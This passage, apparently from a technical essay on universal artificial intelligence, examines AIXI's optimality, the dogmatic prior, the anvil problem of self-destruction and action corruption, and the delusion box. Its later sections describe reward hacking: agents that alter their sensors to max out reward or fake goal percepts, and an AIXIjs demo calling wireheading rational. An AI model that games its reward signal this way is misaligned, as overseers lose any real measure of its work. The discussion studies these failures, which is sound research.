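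Unlike AIXI, some agents are asymptotically optimal. One of them uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly picking an environment at random according to its current weights and acting for a while as though that environment were the true one. Leike and his colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which requires the expected gap to shrink to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved the strong version for agents that don't keep becoming more far-sighted. In 2015, Leike and Hutter had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the proof they relied on covers only deterministic policies. A randomised policy can explore with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, so that it explores less and less often but never stops.

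The example with the irreversible action suggests that this does not make the other agents better standards than AIXI. Thompson sampling has a 10% chance of picking the second environment on each draw, so it is certain to pick it eventually, and the agent then takes action 1. If the first environment is the true one, the agent earns nothing from then on. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy can do better from inside a trap. Under the original weights, its expected long-run reward per step is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the agent that never takes action 1.

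Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assumed that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever. They proved that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will then, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, which they count as being incapacitated. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, including whatever would destroy it. As an alternative, they designed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

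So asymptotic optimality is objective, but it is a dubious ideal for a world with real dangers. Leike reports Toby Ord's summary that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal is therefore weak evidence against AIXI.

### The dogmatic prior

The dependence on the reference machine is more damaging. Leike and Hutter proved that a poor choice of machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. They call the resulting weights the dogmatic prior.

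The proof uses a specially built environment $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Because $\pi$ is computable, a program can check the agent's actions against it, so $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class. The new mixture gives half of the total weight to $\nu$ and a small amount to $\xi$:

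$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu \;+\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every environment in the class still has a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so percepts don't change their normalized weights, which stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ respectively.

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, these weights are about 0.99 and 0.0099. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most the maximum value of 1 under $\xi$, so the agent expects at most 0.0099 from it. Following $\pi$ is worth more than 0.01 unless $\pi$ has very poor prospects. The agent therefore follows $\pi$, learns nothing about what would have happened otherwise, and faces the same choice at the next step. This is the same as the earlier example, except that every action that departs from $\pi$ takes the place of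 action 1.

The foolishness can last forever. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and receives 1 for each correct prediction. Suppose $\pi$ gets every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will earn 1/3 per step, and someone tossing a coin would earn 1/2. (An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes this, since no threat about the distant future can deter it.)

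Solomonoff's theory of prediction has no comparable weakness. For a computable, deterministic sequence, changing the reference machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A bad prior is eventually corrected by the data, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can keep it from taking the actions that would correct that prior.

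Leike and Hutter say that one should regard machines like the dogmatic one as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for naturalness. One could require that the machine and some ordinary machine be able to simulate each other using short programs. The dogmatic machine easily passes half of this test, since for $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 it needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. The other half, in which the ordinary machine simulates the dogmatic one, is harder to pass if $\pi$ takes long to describe, but many foolish policies are simple. The test also assumes that we already know which machines are ordinary, which is what it was supposed to establish. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

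Legg-Hutter intelligence has the same problem. AIXI has the highest score only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. For any fixed measure, some other machine gives AIXI a score as close as one likes to the lowest possible. One can also fix the agent and choose a measure that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action brings reward 0 forever and any other first action brings reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Under some reference machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

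Two further constructions reach the same conclusion. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions, Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one. All combinations of bits have equal weight, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. The other construction, from Leike's thesis, concerns AIXI*tl*, which runs a program only after finding a proof that the program never overestimates its future reward. Leike describes a machine that behaves exactly like an ordinary one, although the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove this in general. No program passes the check on that machine, so AIXI*tl* has nothing to run.

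In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." In 2015, he and Leike concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", but that it may still serve as a gold standard. Leike later wrote in his thesis that no optimality result remains for AIXI that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise states that with some universal priors, AIXI never converges to acting optimally.

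### Two replies

Wyeth does not think these results are much of an obstacle to the theory. He takes them to show that a reference machine is never a neutral expression of ignorance. A concept that is simple in one language may be complicated in another, so choosing a machine amounts to giving the agent some knowledge. He also thinks it is reasonable for an agent to refuse an experiment it judges too risky, and that this is the best one can expect from a general agent. Its trainers can correct any misconceptions by giving it a suitable history of actions and percepts as data.

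In the example, an agent that believes action 1 will ruin it with probability 0.9 is right to avoid that action, just as a hungry hiker is right to avoid an unfamiliar mushroom. The point about risk therefore supports AIXI as an account of how to choose given one's beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are sensible. The hiker has heard of people who died from eating mushrooms, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior expects disaster only because of the language used to write its hypotheses. "Knowledge" is also too generous a term for what the machine supplies, since a machine can build in a falsehood just as easily.

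Supplying data works when the trainers know more than the agent. If they know that the second environment is the true one, they can make the agent take action 1, and it will immediately observe that the harm it predicted does not occur. Otherwise, they are taking the same risk on its behalf. In either case, the formula alone no longer identifies the best behaviour, because the result depends on what the trainers choose to show the agent.

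Another reply is that AIXI learns how much reward its own policy will bring. As it follows that policy, its estimate converges to the true value, for any reference machine and any true environment in the class. Leike and Hutter accept this guarantee but point out that an agent that explores too little won't learn about parts of the environment its policy doesn't reach, which may offer more reward.

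This reply defends AIXI as a learner but does little to defend it as a guide to action. The agent in the example expects and receives a reward of 0.5 at every step, so its predictions are perfect from the start, but it may still be missing half of the available reward. Likewise, the agent that gets every third bit right can estimate its own poor performance very accurately and still regard every alternative as worse.

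Genewein and colleagues take the dependence on the choice of universal machine more seriously than Wyeth does when he writes on his own. Textbooks often treat the choice as irrelevant because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed overhead, but Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Experience of our world would then, in effect, serve the purpose that the choice of machine was supposed to serve. They also mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

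### Worlds outside the class

All these notions of optimality are relative to a class of environments, and AIXI's class contains no world in which AIXI itself exists. Asymptotic optimality and the guarantee about predictions both assume that the true environment is in the class, so neither is guaranteed in a world that contains AIXI. AIXI would still be Bayes-optimal there, because that only requires it to have the highest expected reward according to its own weights, but it would give no weight to the world it was in.

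Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's optimality extends to every physically realizable environment if a Turing machine can simulate all physical processes. They also list AIXI's absence from its own environment class as a shortcoming of the theory. These statements are consistent because, if physics is computable, nothing physical can be AIXI, and so leaving AIXI out of the class excludes no physical world. The absence is therefore not a problem for someone who treats AIXI purely as a standard. It is more of a problem if the standard is meant to guide an agent in dealing with being part of the world, and some researchers have responded by enlarging the class until it contains the agents.

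### A standard relative to a prior

The first premise of the defence was that AIXI specifies the best behaviour for an agent in an unknown computable world. This is true only relative to a given reference machine. We can still use such a standard to show that an agent chooses badly given its own beliefs, for example when it passes up an experiment that would sacrifice little reward now and probably bring more later. But we cannot use it to fault the beliefs themselves, provided that they give some weight to every environment in the class and that the agent updates them correctly.

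AIXI is therefore an upper bound only on measures of intelligence that use its own universal Turing machine. On other measures, almost any agent can beat it. Two people who use different machines may disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent, and the theory gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

Anyone who predicts what AIXI would do with an anvil, whether as a critic or as a defender, has to assume something about the reference machine, which the formula leaves open. "Never touch an anvil" and "drop the first anvil you find" are both computable policies, and for each there is a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it as long as the expected rewards stay above a small threshold.

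## The anvil problem under the defence

If AIXI is only a standard, an anvil cannot destroy it, but people still apply the standard to particular cases, including a machine that could destroy itself with its next action. AIXI's formula ranks that action like any other, by expected reward. A strange enough reference machine can make that action rank high or low, so the discussion from here on assumes an ordinary reference machine.

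Imagine a robot with 100 steps ahead of it that normally earns 0.5 per step. At the first step, and only then, it can drop an anvil on its own computer. If the blow is harmless, two later rewards rise from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 1 in total. If the blow is fatal, the robot earns nothing from then on. Let $p$ be the probability that AIXI gives to the fatal outcome. Leaving the anvil alone is worth 50, and dropping it is worth $51(1-p)$, so dropping it is better only if

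$$51(1-p) > 50, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \tfrac{1}{51} \approx 0.02.$$

With 1,000 steps ahead, $p$ would have to be below about 0.2%. The arithmetic is correct, and a person with the same beliefs who cared only about reward ought to choose the same way. The anvil is a problem only if AIXI keeps $p$ very low even after everything the robot could have learned about anvils, computers and itself.

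### Bensinger's argument

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger gives reasons to expect this. Pieced together from a long dialogue, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AIXI can foresee a falling anvil only as a cause of further percepts, since none of its hypotheses can describe damage to its memories or its way of choosing.
2. Its percepts have never stopped before, and the simplest programs that fit its past go on producing more of them.
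3. So AIXI gives little weight to its destruction, and it will try the anvil if a simple enough hypothesis promises a reward for doing so.

Xia, the fictional defender, proposes a scanner that reports the state of each of the machine's transistors as a percept. AIXI could then build a detailed model of its own hardware. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's reports but would never suppose that its choices depend on the transistors. He finds it hard to say what AIXI would expect after the anvil hit it. A robot that had noticed grit on its lens might expect to see better without its camera. One that knew more about its hardware might expect to lift heavier things without its clumsy body.

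### Teaching by punishment

Xia next suggests Hutter's own remedy, a human teacher who presses a button to lower the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. The robot learns to leave the anvil alone without understanding death. Solomonoff's method generalizes extremely well, so after lessons about eight deadly things, the robot should recognize a ninth.

Bensinger objects that the robot would learn what its programmers consider deadly. When it meets a danger they have never thought of, it will correctly predict that nobody will press the button and have no reason to hold back. The punishments it has experienced are also small and brief, so it could still suppose that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. The programmers could make the punishments grow steeply towards the edge, until the robot feared losing as much as it could ever earn, but fear of that one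 punishment might then dominate everything it did. The robot can also see its teacher's hands move towards the button before every punishment, so it will suspect that nothing bad happens at cliffs when the teacher is away, and it will be right about the punishments.

The method is even harder to use for some jobs. A robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliffs, so its teachers can't simply punish it for going near them.

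How much these objections matter depends on what the robot hopes to gain. In the example it hopes for 1, and an expected fine of slightly more than 1 keeps it away from the anvil at any value of $p$. If it hoped for 50, the same fine would do very little to deter it. The fine doesn't change $p$ in either case, because the robot has learned something about its teacher but nothing about anvils.

### Death inside the formalism

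Bensinger's argument seems to imply that AIXI has no way to represent its own death. In fact it has one, because the probabilities that an environment gives to the next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) \;=\; 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

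Suppose that only two percepts can follow the action $a_t$ and that the environment $\nu$ assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies. If it dies, no percept arrives, and without a percept the policy specifies no next action.

One can also picture death as a state in which the agent sees the same thing forever and earns nothing. Martin and colleagues proved that the two pictures are equivalent for an agent that maximizes reward. They add a percept for death, which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it occurs, and give it the missing probability. This leaves the value of every policy unchanged, because the added histories contribute only zeros. One of the anonymous specialists who commented on Bensinger's criticisms had earlier said informally that the end of all observations hardly differs from an endless "black" with a fixed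 reward.

An agent can avoid death without any concept of it. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its true environment never takes an action that means certain, immediate death, provided that rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0. AIXI's way of choosing actions therefore leads to sensible behaviour around anvils once the agent's beliefs are right.

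It also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is negative, the same agent seeks death, because the zeros that follow death are higher than any reward it could get by staying alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, leaving the anvil alone is worth −50, a harmless blow −49 and a fatal one 0, so the robot drops the anvil whatever $p$ is. Shifting all rewards by a constant normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here the reward after death stays at 0. Anyone who applies the standard to a mortal machine must therefore decide what death is worth. The usual convention, with rewards between 0 and 1, makes death the worst possible outcome.

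### How likely is an ending that has never happened?

AIXI can represent a fatal anvil, but it also has to give that hypothesis enough weight. Xia suggests adding programs that halt, or that print a symbol for death and then nothing else. Bensinger replies that for every such program there is a shorter one that prints the same past and then continues. He imagines a toaster that burns and cuts you in freak accidents one morning. You might expect another injury if you tried again, but you would hardly expect the universe to end. He thinks AIXI would give its own death a similarly low probability.

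Xia counters with the series 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. A good guess is that it continues with 2 and then stays at 0 forever, so a predictor that has never seen a zero can still predict an endless run of them. Bensinger replies that a robot's history isn't so regular. By the time it reaches a cliff, it has been through many irregular ups and downs, and every punishment has eventually stopped.

The fatal hypothesis can still affect AIXI's choice if its program is longer than the harmless one. In the example, AIXI leaves the anvil alone if the fatal hypothesis has more than 1/50 of the weight of the harmless one. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the fatal program may be up to five bits longer than the harmless one, which is very little room for a rule about anvils and computers. A robot with a million steps ahead of it would have more to lose, so its fatal program could be 18 bits longer.

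It also isn't obvious that the fatal program is the longer one. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* argued that once AIXI has found a program that simulates the physical world, that program would need a special rule to keep producing percepts after the blow, exempting one lump of matter from the laws that govern the rest. Another commenter replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight already singles out that lump as the source of the percepts.

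Who is right seems to depend on what the anvil hits. Suppose AIXI's best program simulates the room and reads the percepts off the cables from the camera and the reward sensor. If the anvil cuts those cables, the simulation produces a dead signal without any special rule. But if the anvil crushes only the processor, the cables still carry a picture. The program also keeps feeding AIXI's actions into the motors, since that has always fitted the data, so it predicts that the robot will go on moving its arms. Damage to the processor is therefore much harder for AIXI to foresee than damage to its senses.

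Living through dangers doesn't teach AIXI that they are dangerous. Suppose it starts out considering two environments equally likely, one safe and the other identical except for a 1% risk of death at every step. The odds of the risky environment against the safe one fall from 1 to about 0.37 after 100 steps, and to about 0.007 after 500. Only the agent's death could raise them, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. This inference has some justification, because at a true risk of 1% per step only about one agent in 150 survives 500 steps, so most agents that survive that long are in the safe environment. But the few survivors in the risky environment become just as confident that they are safe.

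The result does not extend to actions that AIXI avoids. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its initial estimate of the risk of jumping doesn't change. They summarize this by saying that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

### Damage as one more environment

The specialist who compared death to an endless "black" also argued that AIXI's hypotheses include damage to the chip. Suppose that after step 718 a fault gives action 1 the effect of action 2. AIXI will still think it took action 1, but it will see the right arm stretch out instead of the left. An environment combined with a computable rule for swapping actions is another computable environment, so AIXI has considered it from the start. The same is true of faulty sensors. If the swap followed no computable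 rule, the specialist added, computable agents couldn't understand it either.

This answers a good part of Bensinger's argument. For planning, it often doesn't matter whether an event changes how AIXI chooses or only what effect its choices have. If the robot's arms will hang limp after the blow, the robot loses the same reward whether its computer fails to make a choice or the choice fails to reach the arms.

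A commenter under Bensinger's essay described a more elaborate hypothesis of this kind. In some programs, AIXI performs one action, and the program then ignores it and hands control of the body to a subroutine that is itself a computable agent. If AIXI's one action drops an anvil on that agent, rewards will fall. Such a program comes close to describing a machine that can be hurt, though AIXI treats the subroutine as a successor and not as itself. The commenter also wondered how AIXI could learn to give these programs a high weight in a world where some mistakes are final, and suggested that it would need innate expectations and tutoring, as humans have.

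The specialist's reply is weakest on damage to memory. A robot that has lost a day's percepts will choose whatever AIXI would choose after the shortened history. No program in AIXI's hypothesis class can compute AIXI's choices in general, so AIXI has no exact hypothesis about what the damaged robot would do and would have to rely on approximate ones.

Bensinger agrees with the specialist that any learner may be ignorant of a new danger, but he separates ignorance from bias. A newborn who has never seen an injury lacks data. He objects that AIXI also starts with a mistaken prior, although its inventor meant it to go wrong only when its data were poor. This matters if the prior keeps AIXI from learning even from good data. If a moderate amount of harmless experience could raise $p$ above 2%, AIXI's bias would be no worse than that of any other learner, since every learner needs some starting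 prior.

### Souls and pain

Hutter does not expect AIXI to drop the anvil. Wyeth, who argued with him about it, reports his reason that people used to believe in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Someone who misunderstands how mind and body are related can still take care of the body. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had also talked to Hutter gave a fuller version, in which AIXI would see its own actions through its camera, much as you see your hand when you write, and form a model of its hardware from what it saw. The commenter said this would not work for the part that produces and stores the actions, which an anvil could destroy.

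Critics objected that pain protected those people, whatever they believed about souls. People who cannot feel pain sometimes blind themselves by poking their eyes to get a reaction, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on injured feet until a surgeon has to amputate. This counts against Hutter's comparison, but also against Bensinger, who had taken the fact that humans don't drop anvils on their heads as a sign that some better way of reasoning exists. If pain is the main thing that keeps people from injuring themselves, human survival is weak evidence about either way of reasoning.

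Wyeth answered that a machine can have an equivalent of pain. Engineers have to build some mechanism for the reward anyway, and they can add sensors that lower it when the body is at risk. They don't need to explain to AIXI what its body is. AIXI will receive the signals long before it can interpret them, and will get better at avoiding them as its model of the world improves. He granted that the engineers would have to protect the machine in the meantime and would probably need a few more tricks in practice.

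Built-in pain avoids some of Bensinger's objections to punishment. It works when no human is near the button, and it responds to actual damage, at least wherever there is a sensor. But it does not rule out a large reward after a brief pain. Engineers also have to add it, because it is not part of AIXI's formula. With a suitable reward, AIXI recommends leaving the anvil alone, but much cruder agents would also leave it alone with such a reward.

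### An agent that recomputes its own choices

Wyeth eventually traced his disagreement with Hutter to a gap in AIXI's definition. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward, which determines what it does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen. Action corruption, in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent's policy selected, can produce such a history. For example, an electrode in the computer might make the robot raise the wrong arm.

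The obvious way to fill the gap is to accept the history as it stands and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller from a friend who has been playing a video game badly. You learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's blunders. An AIXI that treats its corrupted actions the same way will not conclude from them that a current in its chip can move its arm, so it has no reason to expect an anvil to do anything worse.

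Wyeth's modified agent ignores the record of its actions and keeps only the percepts. At every step, it works out from the beginning what AIXI would have done:

$$a^*(e)_t := \pi^{\text{AIXI}}\bigl(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\bigr), \qquad \pi^{\text{off}}(a_{<t}\,e_{<t}) := \pi^{\text{AIXI}}\bigl(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\bigr)$$

The first action $a^*(e)_1$ is AIXI's opening choice. The second is AIXI's choice after that action and the percept that actually arrived, and so on up to the present. The policy $\pi^{\text{off}}$ takes a history of real actions $a$ and percepts $e$, replaces the real actions with the recomputed ones, and takes the action AIXI would take next. If the robot can see itself, its percepts show what its body did. When an arm moves differently from the recomputed choice, hypotheses in which the electrode redirects the arm gain weight because they account for the mismatch.

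His theorem compares two situations. Let $f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i})$ be the probability that the body carries out $a'_i$ when the policy has selected $a_i$, and let $f\circ\pi$ be the policy $\pi$ with this corruption applied to its actions. One can also treat the corruption as a feature of the world, by defining an altered environment that corrupts each action it receives before responding to it:

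$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i})$$

Writing $\mu^\pi$ for the probabilities of histories when the policy $\pi$ acts in the environment $\mu$, Wyeth proved that

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi^{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}) \;=\; (\mu_f)^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}\bigl(a^*(e)_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}\bigr), \quad\text{and so}\quad V_\mu^{f\circ\pi^{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}.$$

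A modified agent whose actions get corrupted is exactly as likely to receive any given series of percepts as an undamaged AIXI in a world where the corruption is one of the rules. This is because both agents select the same actions after the same percepts, and $f$ then alters those actions with the same probabilities. The modified agent's expected total reward is therefore the same as the undamaged AIXI's.

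Wyeth concludes that the modified agent deals optimally with computable corruption. But the theorem shows only that this agent earns what AIXI would earn in $\mu_f$, and an agent that knew $\mu_f$ might earn far more. If AIXI explores too little there, or has an unfortunate reference machine, the modified agent does equally badly. Wyeth notes that a version of the theorem holds for any deterministic policy. It holds even for a robot that always takes the same action, so it can't be evidence that a policy copes well with damage.

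The theorem also doesn't cover corrupted memory. The agent needs the true list of percepts to recompute its choices, and if an anvil scrambles that list, the agent will recompute them from a false history. Bensinger had raised a similar difficulty about punishing AIXI for tampering with its memories, since the tampering might make it forget the punishment. The theorem does cover a fatal blow, which counts as a corruption after which the body does nothing, whatever the policy selects.

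Wyeth thinks the modified agent is unlikely to learn so much from the electrodes that it decides its choices have no effect. Its arms do obey the physics of its chip, but the chip's behaviour is very hard to predict from physics, whereas the recomputed choice matches the movement every time the machine works properly. The agent should therefore favour the hypothesis that its choices control its arms, except during tampering. Wyeth is less sure that the agent could discover its place in the world just by observing that computers exist, and he leaves open how approximations of it would treat gains in their own computing power. The Alignment Forum's entry on the anvil problem now mentions the argument that such a redefinition may fix the problem in practice.

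### Which action goes into the record

The modified agent matters because of what the robot can learn before it gets hold of an anvil. Suppose its engineers gently tap the processor while the robot selects "raise left arm", and the camera shows the right arm rising instead. The robot weighs two hypotheses. On the fatal hypothesis, blows to the processor interfere with the robot's movements, and an anvil would stop them for good. On the harmless hypothesis, blows to the processor do nothing, and the wrong arm rose for some unrelated reason. Suppose the odds of the fatal hypothesis start at 1 to 1,000. If the robot selects "left" during a tap, the probability that the right arm rises is 90% under the fatal hypothesis and 10% under the harmless one.

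| Action in the record | Odds of fatal after one tap | After two taps | $p$ after two taps | Value of dropping the anvil | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended ("left") | 9 to 1,000 | 81 to 1,000 | 7.5% | 47.2 | 50 |
| Executed ("right") | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.9 | 50 |

If the record contains the intended action, each tap multiplies the odds by 9, and two taps are enough to save the robot. If it contains the executed action, the robot reads that it raised its right arm and then saw the arm go up, which both hypotheses predict equally well. It is odd that the robot raised its right arm at all, but AIXI's hypotheses assign no probability to actions, so the action is not evidence for either hypothesis, and $p$ would still be 0.1% after a thousand taps.

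The example makes learning look easier than it is, because it leaves out the hypothesis that taps redirect the arm but anvils are harmless, which no number of taps can rule out. Wyeth relies on Ockham's razor. A law under which slight interference does slight damage and a crushing blow does permanent damage should be simpler than one that makes an exception for anvils. This is plausible, though he doesn't prove it. In the example, the version in which the anvil is fatal needs only about 2% of the weight that remains after the taps.

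Ordinary learning programs show a similar effect. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained several of them on a small grid where the program had to reach a goal and could drink a bottle of whisky on the way. The whisky brought a small reward, but afterwards many of the program's moves came out at random, mostly away from the goal. One program used Q-learning, a standard method that values each move as if the best available move will follow it. After 100 million training steps, it drank the whisky. It had recorded the moves that were executed, not the ones it chose. An executed step towards the goal brings the program just as close after drinking as before, so drinking never lowered its estimates. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the program recorded its chosen moves instead, it would learn that they go astray after drinking, and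 would avoid the bottle.

One version of a method called Sarsa also used a record of executed moves, but it learned to leave the whisky alone because it valued each move by the moves that really came next, including drunken ones. AIXI is closer to Q-learning in this respect, since its formula takes the best action at every future step. The comparison is limited because a program can drink the whisky thousands of times and learn from the results, while a robot can be destroyed by an anvil only once.

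Another approach is to require the hypotheses to explain the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter analysed an agent of this kind, joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence to predict. For such an agent, an arm movement it would not have chosen could be evidence even in a record of executed actions. But they showed that if an adversary picks the actions, the agent's predictions can fail even in a very simple world where each percept repeats the action before it. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 makes deterministic environments learnable again. It is not known whether joint AIXI would ever pick the misleading actions itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Wyeth and Hutter used the agent to illustrate the difficulties and did not offer it as a good solution.

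The anvil problem is awkward for the defence because two engineers could apply AIXI to the same robot, with the same reference machine and the same rewards, and get opposite advice about the anvil. The formula uses one symbol for the action AIXI selects and the action the environment receives, but in a machine these can differ, and the engineers may record different ones in the history. A defender may reply that the symbol stands for the result of AIXI's maximization, so only the intended action belongs in the history. Wyeth's agent would then be a correct application of AIXI rather than a repair to it. This is a good reply as long as the blow affects only the robot's movements. If it alters the stored percepts, the robot has no correct history to apply the formula to.

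## The delusion box under the defence

The delusion box changes each percept before the agent receives it, so the agent's record of what it did and what it received stays accurate. By contrast, a blow that scrambles a robot's memory leaves it without a true history. This matters for the defence because the anvil problem requires a computer for the anvil to hit, while the delusion-box problem requires only a world that contains such a box. AIXI already considers such worlds, and its formula already specifies what to do in them.

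### A box inside the hypothesis class

In the notation used for AIXI, the box that Ring and Orseau added to the environment works as follows:

$$a_t = (d_t,\,a'_t), \qquad e_t = d_t(e'_t).$$

Here $a'_t$ is the ordinary action, $e'_t$ is the inner environment's percept, and $d_t$ is the function that the agent chose for the box. The inner environment does not receive $d_t$. The agent has to learn that its actions have two parts, as it would learn any other regularity.

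AIXI's percepts come from a finite set, so each $d_t$ is a table listing what to show in place of each percept. If a percept consists of one of two observations and a reward of 0 or 1, there are four percepts and 4⁴ = 256 possible tables, so choosing a table is an ordinary action from a finite set. A program for the whole world needs the inner environment's program and a few extra lines to look up the table. If the inner environment is computable, so is the world with the box, and on an ordinary reference machine the extra lines make its weight smaller than the inner environment's only by a fixed factor.

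A world with a delusion box belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. The agent and the world still affect each other only through actions and percepts, as the Cartesian boundary requires. A defender can answer the anvil problem by pointing out that AIXI gives zero prior probability to any world that contains AIXI. That answer does not work for the delusion box, because this world contains the box but not AIXI.

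*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, includes a simple world of this kind. The agent moves around a grid, and no anvil in the grid could hit the computer that runs the agent. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward becomes the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The accompanying text calls this wireheading and describes it as "almost by definition" the most rational choice for a reward maximizer. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the name to rats that neglected to eat so that they could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

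### How many steps make the box worthwhile

Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step. The box pays 1 per step, but setting it up takes two steps that earn 0. With $m$ steps left, honest work is worth $0.7m$ and the box is worth $m-2$, so the box is better if

$$m-2 > 0.7m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m > \tfrac{2}{0.3} \approx 6.7.$$

| Steps left | Honest work | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 5 |
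| 20 | 14 | 18 |
| 100 | 70 | 98 |

The box is the better choice when the agent has at least seven steps left. If the future is infinite and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the box is better when γ² is above 0.7, which means γ is above about 0.84. Ring and Orseau's own box needs no setup, so it would be better even for an agent with a single step left.

The agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to this, and suppose that an agent that looks for a box and finds none loses two steps and returns to work. Trying is then worth $p(m-2) + (1-p)\,0.7(m-2)$, which is more than $0.7m$ if

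$$p > \frac{14}{3(m-2)}.$$

An agent needs less evidence the further ahead it looks. With 100 steps left, $p$ has to be above 4.8%, but with 1,000 steps left, it only has to be above 0.5%.

Ring and Orseau give a more cautious threshold, $p > 1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward without the box. For $\bar r = 0.7$ this is 77%. They assume the worst case for the box, in which an agent that looks for a box in vain gets no reward and an agent that works honestly in a world without one gets the maximum. Even under these assumptions, looking for the box has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above the threshold.

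### Four agents and one box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (AIXI is an example) | The reward in each percept | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those percepts |
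| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many environments as possible by some distant step | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of a success for each step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly and three to fake it, a probability of 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128, that the box exists is enough to make it try faking it. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar reason to replace a complicated world with a constant signal.

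The knowledge-seeking agent learns from percepts that conflict with some of the programs it is considering. It learns nothing about the inner environment from a percept it has written itself, so if it always used the box, it could not distinguish between the worlds that contain one. It has to observe the inner environment to narrow them down.

As Hibbard observes, these arguments are not complete proofs. For the reward-seeking agent, the algebra is sound once the agent gives the box enough probability, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to do so. AIXI may stop exploring long before then. Their conclusion about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

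The gap in the argument about AIXI does not help the defence much. It shows that AIXI might fail to discover a box, but the puzzle is about what AIXI does once it believes there is one. The calculation above fully determines that, given $p$ and $m$.

### Accepting the verdict

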